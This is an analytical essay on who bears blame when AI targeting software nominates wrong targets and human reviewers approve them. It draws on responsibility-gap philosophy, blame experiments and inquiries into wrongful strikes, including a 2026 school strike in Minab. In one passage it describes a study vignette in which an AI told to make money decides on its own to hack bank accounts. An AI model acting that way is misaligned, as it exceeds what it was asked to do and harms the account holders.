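In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed many hands as the first of four barriers to accountability in a society that relies on computers for important functions. The other three are bugs, which developers may dismiss as unavoidable; the computer as scapegoat, when people blame a machine as if it were a moral actor; and ownership without liability, when companies own software but escape responsibility for what it does. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) revisit all four for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*.

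Armies, vendors and states can each deflect responsibility for targeting decisions. An army that calls a 10% error rate a fact of life treats it as a technical fault, although somebody decided to proceed despite it. A vendor can point out that its product only supports decisions that soldiers make. The philosopher Peter Asaro, in remarks reported by the Future of Life Institute, worried that states would blame malfunctioning systems instead of taking responsibility for their own decisions.

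That last worry is the reverse of Elish's, because the blame falls on the computer. An armed force could tell the public that the software failed and tell a disciplinary board that the analyst should have caught the error, without mentioning whoever chose the threshold in either case.

### The responsibility gap

So far, the difficulty has been finding the people responsible, but Andreas Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines create cases in which there may be nobody to find. He began with the ordinary rule that the operator is responsible for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer for one that doesn't. The rule is fair because the operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, and so control it.

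A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings in use, and nobody in the building told it to do so. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of their actions.

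Matthias considered human review only in a footnote, about a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. The "trivial solution", he wrote, would be to have an expert verify every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but if an expert were always available, nobody would need the program. Armies have adopted this solution using the analysts they already have. But they use nomination software to produce more targets than those analysts could find, so there can again be too few analysts to review them. Matthias's objection doesn't quite defeat the solution, because checking a target may take less work than finding one. But it gets stronger as an army cuts the checking to keep up with the software.

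Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and asks whom a court should try. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and in any case they could not predict what it would learn. The commanding officer took a risk by sending it out, but if the machine really chooses its own targets, the officer didn't control the choice. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. If courts insisted that officers were guilty, officers would sometimes be "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

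Sparrow thought that human approval would avoid the problem until combat became too fast for a human to be involved. But he saw that a version of it remains even when a person makes the final decision. His example is a fighter pilot whose display turns radar data into icons marking friend or foe. He asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the icon is wrong, and leaves the question open. A target reviewer is in much the same position as the pilot.

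The size of the responsibility gap depends on what nobody could foresee. By the officers' account, the Israeli army could foresee roughly how many of Lavender's names would be wrong, though not which ones. The gap is therefore smaller for nomination software than for Sparrow's aircraft. It covers errors that reasonable testing would have missed, for instance if militants changed how they used their phones and the error rate rose before anyone could have noticed.

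### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps. In this one, the culpability gap, everyone involved has a legitimate excuse, so nobody deserves blame. They add that bureaucracies and companies have long produced this gap without learning machines.

A moral accountability gap opens when people can't explain their own conduct to others, as when a reviewer who is asked about a name can say only that the score was high. In a public accountability gap, citizens can't get an explanation from a public body, perhaps because a contractor won't disclose how its system works. An active responsibility gap arises before any harm, when people don't recognise their duty to prevent it or can't fulfil that duty. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's military example, personnel who know they must obey international law may still use a new AI weapon illegally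 because they are poorly trained or can't resist pressure from superiors.

Closing one responsibility gap can leave the others open. If a court convicted a reviewer, the public would have someone to blame, but the dead man's family might still not learn why the software had selected him as a target, and the next reviewer would face the same pressure.

### Nobody, the wrong person, or nobody within reach

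People who complain that no one is accountable for a strike may mean any of three things. One way to tell these meanings apart is to imagine an investigator who can open every file and question everyone.

Sometimes everybody took reasonable care and nobody could have foreseen the error, in which case nobody is to blame. Matthias mentions a remotely operated Mars vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm, a loss that society would bear without blaming anyone. A family that has lost someone to such an error still has a strong claim to compensation and an explanation.

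The person who takes the blame may have had much less to do with the error than others who escaped it. Reviewers risk this because their instructions can conflict. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog predicts that operators of military robots will risk insubordination if they act too slowly and a breach of the conventions if they consider too little. Reviewers may also get no credit for the errors they catch. An article on AIhub points out that the human in a crumple zone continuously does corrective work that prevents most failures, and that people then credit the AI with the resulting reliability.

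Or she may find people who are plainly at fault, but whom secrecy, contracts or the division of work had put beyond the reach of ordinary inquiry. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, come close to this diagnosis. They say American and Israeli operators have formal authority to veto every machine-nominated target, but within arrangements "structured in ways that make genuine control improbable". They rely heavily on press investigations and other people's legal analysis. Even if genuine control is improbable, that doesn't prove anyone intended it to be. A chain can become unaccountable through a series of sensible-looking decisions about staffing and software. Matthias himself now stresses power more than prediction, and told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

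One of these outcomes can lead to another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, citing Danaher, note that the wish for a scapegoat may grow when no one can legitimately be blamed. Thompson observes that when a leader publicly "takes responsibility", the search for others who are responsible often stops early and the leader suffers few consequences. A reviewer's signature can also stop the search, but a reviewer is less likely than a leader to avoid serious consequences.

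### Why five checks may be no better than one

Adding more checks to an error-prone chain may backfire. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned that extra protection can do this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which discusses the rush to post more guards at American nuclear sites after 2001. He gave three reasons, which Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* sets out and tests in a computer simulation. One fault may defeat every layer at once, which engineers call a common-mode error. People may relax because they expect a colleague to catch the problem. They may also take bigger risks because they feel protected.

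Suppose 1,000 people are wrongly nominated as targets, and each nomination goes through five checks that each miss half of the errors reaching them. If the checks are independent, about 31 people (1,000 × 0.5⁵) get through all five. But if all five checkers consult the same wrong record, and whatever convinces the first also convinces the other four, they all miss the same half and 500 people get through. Adding a sixth independent check would cut the 31 to about 16, but a sixth check that relied on the same record in the same way would still let all 500 through.

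Most real chains probably fall in between. If 200 of the wrong nominations came from a shared record and the other 800 from unrelated slips, 100 of the first group would get through and 25 of the second. The total of 125 is four times the figure from the independent calculation, and most of these errors come from the shared record, where further checks of the same record won't find them. In the Lavender case, a second and third officer listening for a male voice would have approved the same man with his brother's phone. Catching the error would have taken a different kind of evidence, such as identification by someone who knew his face.

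Slacking alone does less damage. If each of the five checkers relaxed and missed 70% of errors, about 168 people would get through. That is over five times as many as 31, but far fewer than the 500 who would get past one careful checker. The five would do worse than that one person only if each missed more than about 87% of errors. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, the pattern was similar. Common-mode errors made security worse as guards were added, while shirking mainly wasted effort and aggravated the common-mode errors. His model is about guards and infiltrators, so it offers a parallel to targeting but no direct evidence about it. He also notes a critic who thinks Sagan overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy.

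In the simulation, overconfidence made the system more vulnerable to a common-mode error but didn't cause a backfire by itself. In targeting, I expect the risk to appear at the threshold.

A commander who believes that five checks let through only 3% of errors may feel safe lowering the qualifying score. Lowering it sends more wrong names into checks that are weaker than he thinks.

### Is there a gap at all?

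Many philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap, on several grounds. One is that a person doesn't become less responsible for an outcome when more people share in it. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, gives the example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Kiener thinks the driver still owes the parents an answer, because he caused a kind of harm that drivers have a duty to guard against. The answer might be short, perhaps only that he did his best and failed. When an automated vehicle kills someone, the same reasoning applies to its engineers, testers, regulators and users, so Kiener sees an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. He also borrows a distinction from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman: a person can be fully responsible without being solely responsible.

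This defeats two excuses a reviewer might offer. The first is that six others contributed, but that doesn't remove the reviewer's own part. The second is that a colleague would have approved the name anyway, but on Kiener's view the person who acted is answerable, not the colleague who would have. However, Kiener is writing about who owes an explanation, while a moral crumple zone is about who gets the blame. A reviewer can owe the family an answer without deserving punishment. Even when many people are answerable, there is no guarantee that more than one will be asked to answer, and Kiener accepts that the real difficulty is dealing with so many answerable people in practice.

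Another reply is that people who deploy a system knowing its error rate are responsible for its errors. Sparrow himself accepts much of this. He says that if the makers disclose that a weapon may hit the wrong targets, responsibility passes to those who send it into battle anyway, as it does with long-range artillery. Himmelreich (2019) goes further, arguing that commanders do control whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, and can be responsible because they are in command. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, an American defence department institute, adds that commanders must reasonably foresee a weapon's effects, and that AI systems can leave a detailed record of the information considered and the options rejected.

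This reply seems right for errors at the expected rate, and it moves most of the responsibility from the reviewer to whoever accepted that rate. It works less well when conditions change, as they did when the army lowered Lavender's threshold, although whoever lowered it should have known that the old error estimate might no longer hold. The reply also assumes that the same person has both the knowledge and the authority, but Thompson points out that the people who know about a defect may not be the ones with the power to fix it. Himmelreich's argument is about command, which a reviewer doesn't have.

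Champagne and Tonkens propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of sufficiently high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Standing matters a great deal because a general who signs one has power over how the army uses the weapon and can refuse. If the army treats a junior analyst's sign-off as a blank check for the software, it has made the analyst a moral crumple zone.

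The last reply is that organisations can be responsible. Porter and colleagues note that the law treats institutions as persons, and that most philosophers who have considered the matter regard them as moral agents. Holding an army responsible makes sense for errors caused by its schedule and thresholds, which no reviewer could have prevented. An army can also pay compensation and change its procedures, which an analyst can't do.

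Thompson objects to holding only the organisation responsible, because its members would then be either all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did. The reviewer who listened carefully but was deceived by a borrowed phone would be judged the same as the reviewer who never listened and the officer who lowered the threshold.

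## Do people blame the human who approved the machine's choice?

Elish's claim is mostly about the blame people receive, which can be far more than they deserve. Psychologists study this by giving participants a short story, or vignette, in which a human and a machine contribute to some harm, and asking how much blame or responsibility each should bear. The experiments below cover cars, hospitals, banks and air strikes. None includes a target reviewer, so their relevance depends on how closely the human's role resembles the reviewer's.

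### Shared control in cars

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, described cars with a main driver and a second driver who could step in. Each driver could be a person or a machine. In every case, the car killed a pedestrian who could have been saved. In one version, the main driver was on a safe course until the second driver took over and swerved into the pedestrian. In the other, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver did nothing.

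When only one driver had made a mistake, people blamed that driver, human or machine, about 60 points more than the innocent one. When both had, people blamed the human more than the machine, by about 17 points in the first study (786 participants) and 13 points in the second (382). The difference arose because people blamed the machine less when the other driver was human. A machine that made the initial mistake was rated 68 if its backup was also a machine, but 57 for the same mistake if its backup was a person. These ratings combined the car and its manufacturer, so a human who failed to intervene reduced the blame on both. In a third study of 586 people, the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, and the difference in blame between human and machine disappeared.

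The story in which both drivers err resembles a wrong nomination that a reviewer lets through, but it doesn't compare the human's blame with their control. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) makes that comparison. Each of its 250 participants read about a car that drove itself well for a long time, then required the driver to take over immediately. The driver failed to, and the car crashed. Depending on the version, the driver had been paying attention, using the entertainment system or daydreaming.

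On a 100-point scale, people rated the driver's responsibility about 65 points higher than the car's and 56 points higher than the manufacturer's. They recognised that a distracted driver was less able to avoid the crash, but this had no detectable effect on how responsible they thought the driver was. They blamed daydreamers about as much as drivers who had chosen to read the news, and didn't shift any blame to the manufacturer.

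Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable because they assume that responsibility shouldn't exceed ability. A participant might answer that the driver's job was to watch the road, so a driver who couldn't react because they weren't watching has no excuse. That seems fair to the driver who was reading, but less fair to one whose mind wandered after a long stretch with nothing to do. The study also defined responsibility broadly, including legal duties and roles, so some participants may simply have been saying whose job it was.

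*Moral reasoning in a digital age* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024) found that when AI made wrong decisions in high-risk situations, people blamed each party according to its perceived duty and capacity to prevent the harm. But observers can easily overestimate that capacity. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues) found that people blame a human more if the human could in theory have taken control. One of its surveys asked 454 Americans about a fully autonomous car that had injured a child (described in ACSH's *The Illusion of Control*). If the car had an override, participants saw the human as more of a cause and found it easier to imagine the human preventing the injury. Both were associated with more blame.

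A reviewer's power to reject a nomination is a kind of manual mode. If the same effect holds in targeting, a "reject" button could lead people to blame the reviewer more, even when the schedule leaves no time for a proper check.

### Triage, lending and lethal strikes

The experiment closest to a reviewer's sign-off is set in a hospital. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) gave 260 people one of three versions of a story in which an AI triage system wrongly gives a patient low priority and the patient dies. In the first version, a nurse had to authorise the system's decisions. In the second, the nurse could intervene when necessary, and in the third, nobody had effective control once the system was running. People held the nurse far less responsible in the third version than in the other two. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers, was above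 1.39, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. People held the nurse about equally responsible in the first two versions, so an army wouldn't necessarily protect its reviewers from blame by having them intervene only in doubtful cases instead of approving every target.

A follow-up with 520 people varied the quality of the system. The better version responded to the reasons that the people involved would consider morally decisive, and someone understood its abilities and limits. When the system lacked these qualities, participants blamed the hospital's IT staff and board more, but they didn't blame the nurse any less. The increases were modest, accounting for about 2% and 3% of the variation in ratings. If people judge target reviewers the same way, exposing a badly designed nomination system would bring its developers and commanders more blame without reducing the blame on the reviewer.

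Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found a similar effect across four studies with 1,801 participants. In the story, a bank's two-member lending team made a mistake, in most versions a harmful one such as discriminating against applicants, and nothing showed which member was at fault. People gave a human team member 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI than when it was a person (d = 0.24 to 0.71). The best-supported explanation was that people see an AI as working within limits set by others, so the human seems to be the one with discretion. The researchers did not preregister the studies, but the effect appeared in all four.

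How a machine is presented probably also affects how much people blame it. Joo found in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* that people blame an AI more when they think it has a humanlike mind. A list of names with scores gives little impression of a mind, so targeting software may draw less blame than a talking robot would.

In a 2019 study closer to the reviewer's work, Bertram Malle and colleagues asked people to judge a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI that had to choose between launching a strike that might kill a child and cancelling it at the risk of a terrorist attack. According to a summary in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, people blamed the human pilot far more for cancelling than for launching, but blamed the artificial agents about equally for either. Malle and colleagues suggest that people see a human pilot as part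 of a chain of command, which helps to justify launching, and are less inclined to see machines this way.

This differs from the usual pattern in moral dilemmas. Tossell and colleagues note that people usually blame humans more for harmful actions and robots more for harmful inaction. If the pilot result also applies to reviewers, they have a reason to approve doubtful names, because the public might judge them more harshly for sparing a real attacker than for endangering a bystander. However, Malle's pilot faced a hard choice about a genuine threat, while a reviewer who approves the wrong man has made a mistake, which the chain of command may not excuse as readily.

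Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, turned Sparrow's example of an aircraft bombing surrendering soldiers into an experiment with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In their version, General Smith sends the aircraft to attack a factory, and its pilot is either Woods, an experienced human, or EMEX2, an AI system. People in all three countries held Smith more responsible when the pilot was the AI (d = 0.58 to 0.73). They also rated the AI's moral responsibility above the midpoint of the scale on average, though lower than Woods's. The combined responsibility of pilot and commander didn't differ significantly according to whether the pilot was human or AI.

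When an AI replaced the human pilot, people put some of the blame on the commander and some on the machine. This is good evidence that the public will hold a senior officer responsible for what an AI does, roughly as American doctrine does. But Smith received less blame than Woods, and there was no reviewer between Smith and the machine. The triage experiment suggests that a reviewer in that position would receive a good deal of blame, which might reduce the general's share or the machine's, or add to the total.

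### When the machine or its maker takes more blame

Studies of cars have had mixed results. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites work by Franklin and colleagues in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested. *Low-rank human-like agents* describes another experiment in which people judged a crash more harshly if automation had caused it, and assigned more responsibility to the automation and its designers.

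Part of the disagreement comes from whether a human could have stepped in. Beckers and colleagues point out that in earlier studies, people shifted responsibility to the vehicle or its manufacturer when the car had no steering wheel, pedals or other means of taking over. The nurse also received much less blame when she had no effective control. If an army let software choose targets without review, the public would probably direct more of its anger at the software, the vendor and the commanders. Adding a reviewer may therefore protect them from blame, even if the reviewer catches very few errors.

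Blame also depends on what each party does. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), one party told the other to make money, and the other decided independently to hack bank accounts. Participants put more blame on the party that did the hacking, whether human or AI. A reviewer might therefore be blamed less than the weapon crew, which is closer to the killing, although the crew can reply that it attacked a target others had already approved.

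People may also judge who is to blame separately from who should pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* mentions a survey in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm done by machines, but expected developers to pay more. A vendor could pay most of the compensation even if the reviewer gets most of the blame.

### How reviewers see their own part

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, argued in the 2000s that a weapons interface can act as a "moral buffer", putting psychological distance between users and the effects of their actions and letting them feel that the automation is responsible. Even when nothing is hidden, an analyst who sees a score, a coloured marker and a box to tick can find that approving a death feels much like any other office task. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, describes how organisations add to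 the problem by turning legal duties into prompts on a screen. The operator remains formally responsible but may lose any practical opportunity to stop and disagree.

Some experimental evidence now supports part of Cummings's argument about design. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023), in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, asked 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy to play drone operators. A display showed allied troops and sometimes an enemy, and the cadets decided whether to attack. They worked without help, then with processed information about the enemy and the risk to allies, or with a recommendation. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, their sense of responsibility averaged 92 without help, 86 with information and 79 with a recommendation. The difference between the two kinds of help was not statistically significant, but even information alone made cadets feel less responsible than they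 did without help.

The cadets still felt largely responsible, and they didn't attack significantly more often with the machine's help. Salatino and colleagues also indirectly measured the cadets' sense of agency, the feeling of having caused something, by asking them to estimate the time between an action and its effect. People usually perceive that time as shorter if they acted voluntarily. The machine's help made no significant difference to the estimates, so it may have changed what the cadets thought about their responsibility without changing how it felt to act. The lives at risk were those of allied soldiers, and the cadets might have felt differently about civilians.

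Nyilasy and colleagues found that participants who imagined being the human on the lending team took more responsibility if their teammate was an AI than if it was another person. Salatino's cadets, by contrast, felt less responsible with a machine's help than when deciding alone. Both findings could be true of the same person, who might feel most responsible when working alone, less with a machine and least with a colleague. The comparison with a human team is more relevant to an army that replaces a team of target analysts with software and one reviewer. That reviewer might feel more responsible than the former team members did.

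### Do outsiders and reviewers disagree?

If reviewers feel less responsible while outsiders hold them more responsible, each side will find the other's reaction hard to understand. Nyilasy's last study, with 601 people, allows a rough check because some participants judged another person on the lending team and others imagined being that person. These are the average responsibility scores out of 100:

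| Whom participants judged | Human teammate | AI teammate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone else | 55.1 | 64.1 |
| Themselves | 45.3 | 55.6 |

People judged themselves less harshly than they judged others, by 9.8 points with a human teammate and 8.5 with an AI. Having an AI teammate raised both scores by about the same amount, so it didn't widen the gap. Participants only imagined being on the team, though, and someone who had spent months approving names under pressure might judge themselves very differently.

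Working under orders could widen the mismatch. *Only giving orders* proposes a "socially pessimistic" hypothesis that neither the person who gives an order nor the person who carries it out feels like the author of the result. An earlier experiment by Pfister and colleagues fits this hypothesis because neither leaders nor followers showed the usual shortening of perceived time. Refusing an order may not restore the feeling of authorship. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* found that officer cadets had a lower sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even when disobeying helped someone. A reviewer who rejects a nomination under pressure may not feel much ownership of that decision, although outsiders see it as the clearest proof that reviewers have a choice.

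Reviewers with moral injury would feel too responsible, rather than not responsible enough. Devitt warns of both problems and proposes interview questions about how responsible operators feel for particular decisions. Moral injury among target reviewers is still mostly a prediction, and the experience of drone crews may not carry over to them. A crew may watch a man for days, kill him and then see his family arrive, while a reviewer may see a target's name for 20 seconds and never learn what happened to him.

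The injury might come later, if an investigation or a news report reveals who the man was. Leichtmann and colleagues found that how much people blamed themselves for an AI's mistake was linked to how capable they thought they were of recognising a wrong classification. An army that tells reviewers they are a reliable safeguard could therefore worsen their guilt when they discover a mistake, particularly if nothing in the file would have revealed it.

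### From a vignette to a military inquiry

Most of these participants were members of the public. Professionals might judge differently, but one small survey suggests they may not always be more lenient. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) asked fire service staff who would be primarily responsible if something went wrong with a self-driving ambulance. Eighteen of them chose the onboard crew under both driving conditions described. Some of the 34 whose written comments the study analysed also mentioned the crew's organisation or the manufacturer.

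A military inquiry differs from a vignette study in ways that could help or harm a reviewer. Participants in a vignette study already know that the machine made a mistake and roughly what the human could do about it, while investigators have to establish this from the army's own records. But investigators can ask how many names the reviewer had to check that day, which a member of the public reading about the strike might never learn.

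Investigators may also need to decide whether someone broke a regulation, which is a narrower question than how much blame the person deserves on a scale of 1 to 7. They might be reluctant to punish an analyst whom the army needs, or to criticise a commander who outranks them. Participants in an online survey don't have to worry about how their answers will affect their careers or the army's morale.

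The vignettes also simplify the kill chain. The triage story named four parties and the strike story named two, whereas a real target passes through at least seven kinds of contributor, some of them secret. Ratings for the driver, nurse or pilot may be high partly because the story draws attention to that person, and people might blame a reviewer much less if the army never names them. People in the place that was bombed may also divide the blame quite differently from survey participants in the country that bombed it.

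## Who has been blamed after wrongful strikes?

Participants in experiments readily blame a human who could have stopped a machine. Military inquiries are a harder test of whether reviewers are moral crumple zones, because they can end careers and the organisation running them usually has its own interests to protect. If reviewers are crumple zones, we would expect someone near the bottom of the kill chain to be punished after a wrongful strike, while the people who set the conditions are not.

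No armed force appears to have published an inquiry into a strike in which software nominated the target and a reviewer approved it. The nearest evidence comes from an air-defence system that misidentified friendly aircraft, three strikes in which people identified the targets, and the American attack on a school in Minab, Iran, where accounts differ on what the software did.

### Four earlier cases

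The closest match is the Patriot, an American missile system that classifies whatever its radar detects and can fire with little human involvement. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed both crew members. The software had misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire at what seemed to be a missile heading for them. Ten days later, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. A British board of inquiry found that the criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad. It also criticised the crew's training and the battery's lack of communications equipment, and thought the Tornado's identification transponder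 had probably failed. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust it. There is no public record of the army punishing either crew. The soldiers could easily have become moral crumple zones, but investigators mostly blamed the system and the way the army used it.

On 3 October 2015, an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. People rather than software chose the target. Afghan forces had asked for an attack on a building held by the Taliban. The aircraft's sensors directed the crew to an open field, so they looked for a building that fitted the description and settled on the hospital. The special forces officer commanding on the ground authorised the strike although he could not see the building. The crew had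 taken off early without loading the list of protected sites. A headquarters received the hospital's coordinates just before the attack but didn't notice that they were on that list. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, blamed human error and failures of process and equipment, and found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. It penalised 16 people, including a general and members of the aircrew, with measures such as reprimands, counselling and retraining. One officer lost a command, but nobody faced criminal charges.

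On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a strike team followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours and concluded that its driver was preparing an Islamic State bombing. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The team's commander approved a drone strike that killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. There is no public sign that software identified Ahmadi as a threat. The Air Force inspector general found confirmation bias and poor communication, but no violation of the law. He noted that a child was visible in the video about two minutes before the strike. That December, the Secretary of Defense accepted his commanders' recommendation to punish no one. A Pentagon spokesman described the strike as a breakdown in process and said it did not result from negligence, misconduct or poor leadership.

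The Israeli military acted much faster after its drones destroyed three World Central Kitchen cars on 1 April 2024, killing seven aid workers. It had approved the charity's convoy in advance, but the officers who ordered the strikes believed they were attacking Hamas gunmen. Again, there is no public evidence that a machine nominated the targets. Four days later the military announced that the strikes had seriously violated its procedures. It dismissed a major who coordinated the brigade's firepower and the brigade's chief of staff, a reserve colonel. It also reprimanded three senior commanders, including the general in charge of the southern front. The dismissed officers had much more authority than the drone operators or a typical target reviewer.

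### The school in the database

American forces struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran. In a U.S. Senate (2026) letter, 25 senators wrote that if the reported toll of at least 175 was correct, this would be the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

The school was on the same block as a naval base belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and its building had once been part of the base. Satellite images show a single compound in 2013, but a fence and a separate entrance for the school in 2016 (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). But the American targeting database continued to list the building as military. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, passed the building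 to Central Command with a code marking it as a military target, according to people briefed on the preliminary findings (The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*).

An analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool had no link to the targeting database, so the correction never reached the commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports, citing a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, that at least two intelligence databases have never had such a link. The central database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and congressional auditors had pointed out long-standing deficiencies by 2020.

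Analysts reviewed the site several more times without correcting the entry. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, complained in a letter to the Secretary of Defense that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". Each review seems to have accepted the label it was supposed to test, which looks like a common-mode error. The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*, reports that the images were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, when the fence had already been up for roughly three years, so their age doesn't fully explain the mistake.

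The Pentagon's target-development platform also had alerts telling users to re-verify old entries. CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that they did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war, and that this directly contributed to the attack on the school. This is almost the reverse of automation bias, because people overrode a sound warning from the software. If the reporting is right, the senior commanders who did so had the authority to order another check.

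Less is known about the reviewers. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that reviewers would normally have checked the targets 24 to 48 hours beforehand and sent anything odd for closer analysis. Central Command reviewed its targets, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for the optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping the vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

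By the four tests of control, these reviewers had a moderate degree of control. They probably did not see the 2019 remark, and Albergotti's sources thought that someone with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target. But an ordinary search could have revealed this error, unlike one caused by a phone borrowed from a brother, since even Iranian business listings included the school. Nobody outside the military knows whether the reviewers had time to search or permission to look beyond the file.

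The military might have been able to give reviewers enough time. The Decoder reports that software suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Spending 20 minutes on each would take about 333 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 42 analysts. The senators pointed out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. But the military may not have had 42 suitable analysts to spare. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

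### The UN mission's finding

On 17 September 2026, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike, and that it was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. According to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a Reuters story, the mission found that American forces had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site without adequately verifying it, and had failed to update their information or confirm that the building was a military objective. The mission called this reckless, a term whose legal meaning is contested, rather than merely negligent, because the US had attacked "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

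*U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children, while the Minab prosecutor counted 156. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (Associated Press, 2026) gives a combined toll of at least 178 for the Minab strike and another on a sports centre in Lamerd, which is consistent with either figure. Iranian state media had earlier reported 182 deaths in Minab alone.

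Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission found the US had intentionally targeted the school building, rather than hitting it by accident with a missile meant for the base. A finding of recklessness suggests that the Americans aimed at the building without making sure what it was, not that they knew they were killing children. Blame for an accurate hit on the wrong building points to the people who supplied, checked and approved the target, whereas blame for a stray missile would point to the weapon or its crew.

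The commander's supposed presence is hard to reconcile with the leaked American account, in which the school was just an old database entry. A report about the commander may have moved an existing target up the list, but no public evidence connects the two. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

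### The Pentagon's unpublished inquiry

The military seems to have worked out the basic facts quickly. CNN's sources said that two stages of the military's damage assessment were complete within a week and indicated that the US was responsible. By 11 March, officials had told The New York Times (2026) that a preliminary investigation had reached the same conclusion. The Pentagon then gave the formal inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named. Lawmakers say the general submitted a report in April.

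That report went to Central Command, whose own decisions it examined. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of the command, told lawmakers the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026)). In July, CNN's sources said the command was still holding the report and had given only a handful of officers access to the interviews. The command had also not requested the third stage of the damage assessment, in which DIA analysts would normally examine all the relevant intelligence.

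One source described this as damage control. About a year earlier, a DIA assessment had contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. A US official told CNN that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage, and that the delay arose because the failures were complex and went back years. This is plausible, since the errors do go back to at least 2016, but it doesn't explain why commanders who were still launching strikes could not see interviews that might have helped them avoid another mistake.

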